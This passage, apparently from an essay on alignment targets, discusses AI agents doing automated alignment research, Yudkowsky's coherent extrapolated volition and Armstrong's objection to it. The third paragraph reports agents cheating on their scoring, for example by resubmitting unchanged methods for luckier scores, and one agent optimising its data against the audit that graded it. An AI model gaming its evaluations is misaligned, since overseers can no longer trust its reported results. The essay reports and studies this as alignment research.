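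Anthropic's summary of the study highlights the result on deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and six people's proposals closed 20% on average. The agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues interpret their results as supporting a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

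A trial on a much larger model was closer to how a company might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to find training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent had optimised its data against Petri, the same kind of audit that produced the final score, so this is weaker evidence than the results on hidden benchmarks.

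The agents in the main experiment had a definition of each failure before they started. Flattery, for example, meant giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. Someone had already decided that this is wrong and which answers are examples of it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that much alignment research involves vague tasks that people find hard to check. On those tasks, agents could produce convincing work with errors that nobody notices, even without trying to deceive anyone. In Chen and colleagues' study, a monitoring model found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. It could look for known tricks, such as resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but could not check whether the researchers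 had defined deception well.

### What people would want if they knew more

The most ambitious proposal for setting the standard predates all these experiments. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that an extremely capable AI system should aim at what people would want under better conditions, rather than what they say they want now. GreaterWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes his conditions, which include "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were".

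Yudkowsky gives a more exact account in the later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. The system would predict what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments as fast as it could, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. It would act on these predicted wants to the extent that most people, improved in this way, would share them. Yudkowsky recommends this only to developers who are extremely confident that they can give a system such a complicated goal.

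The proposal handles some cases well, such as the man who wrongly thinks that evening coffee will keep him awake, who would get coffee. It is less clear what to do when the improvement changes what someone cares about. Nobody can know everything and report back, so a system also has to predict the result, and there is no direct way to check its answer.

Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, objected that extrapolation could lead somewhere terrible through steps that each seem reasonable. He imagined a version of himself who wants to be more altruistic and so extends his concern to animals. The next version can't find a sharp boundary between living things that matter and those that don't, so he extends it to all of them. Later versions come to value objects too. The last one is distressed that living things keep damaging other valuable things, and decides to destroy all life and preserve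 what is left. Each version approves of the next, but the original Armstrong would be horrified by the last. Armstrong claims only that this could happen, and he would want his original values to win if the extrapolated ones conflicted greatly with them.

Some readers replied that Yudkowsky did not propose this, because knowing more and thinking faster is different from repeatedly redesigning one's own character. This is fair to the later definition, which mostly adds knowledge, speed and self-control. It is less convincing for the 2004 wording, because becoming "more the people we wished we were" lets people's wishes about themselves alter their values. The requirement of agreement gives better protection, because the system would not act on the changed values if only a few people drifted in Armstrong's direction. But that requirement would not help if the same arguments persuaded nearly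 everyone.

Another reply was to let the person at the start examine the values at the end and reject them. Readers discussed restricting communication between the two, for instance to short factual statements in text, so that the later version couldn't brainwash the earlier one. But people sometimes reject changes that would make them better. A committed racist might reject his less racist future self, and one reader concluded that this might have to be accepted. A veto protects bad starting values as much as good ones, and whoever decides how much weight to give it is already setting part of the standard.

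Researchers could use Klingefjord and colleagues' moral graph to study the problem on a small scale with real people. Its participants judged only single steps, so a value can reach the top without anyone endorsing the whole path that leads to it. Researchers could show participants the first and last values of a long path and ask whether the last is wiser than the first. If many said no, the researchers would have to choose between the step-by-step judgements and the direct comparison.
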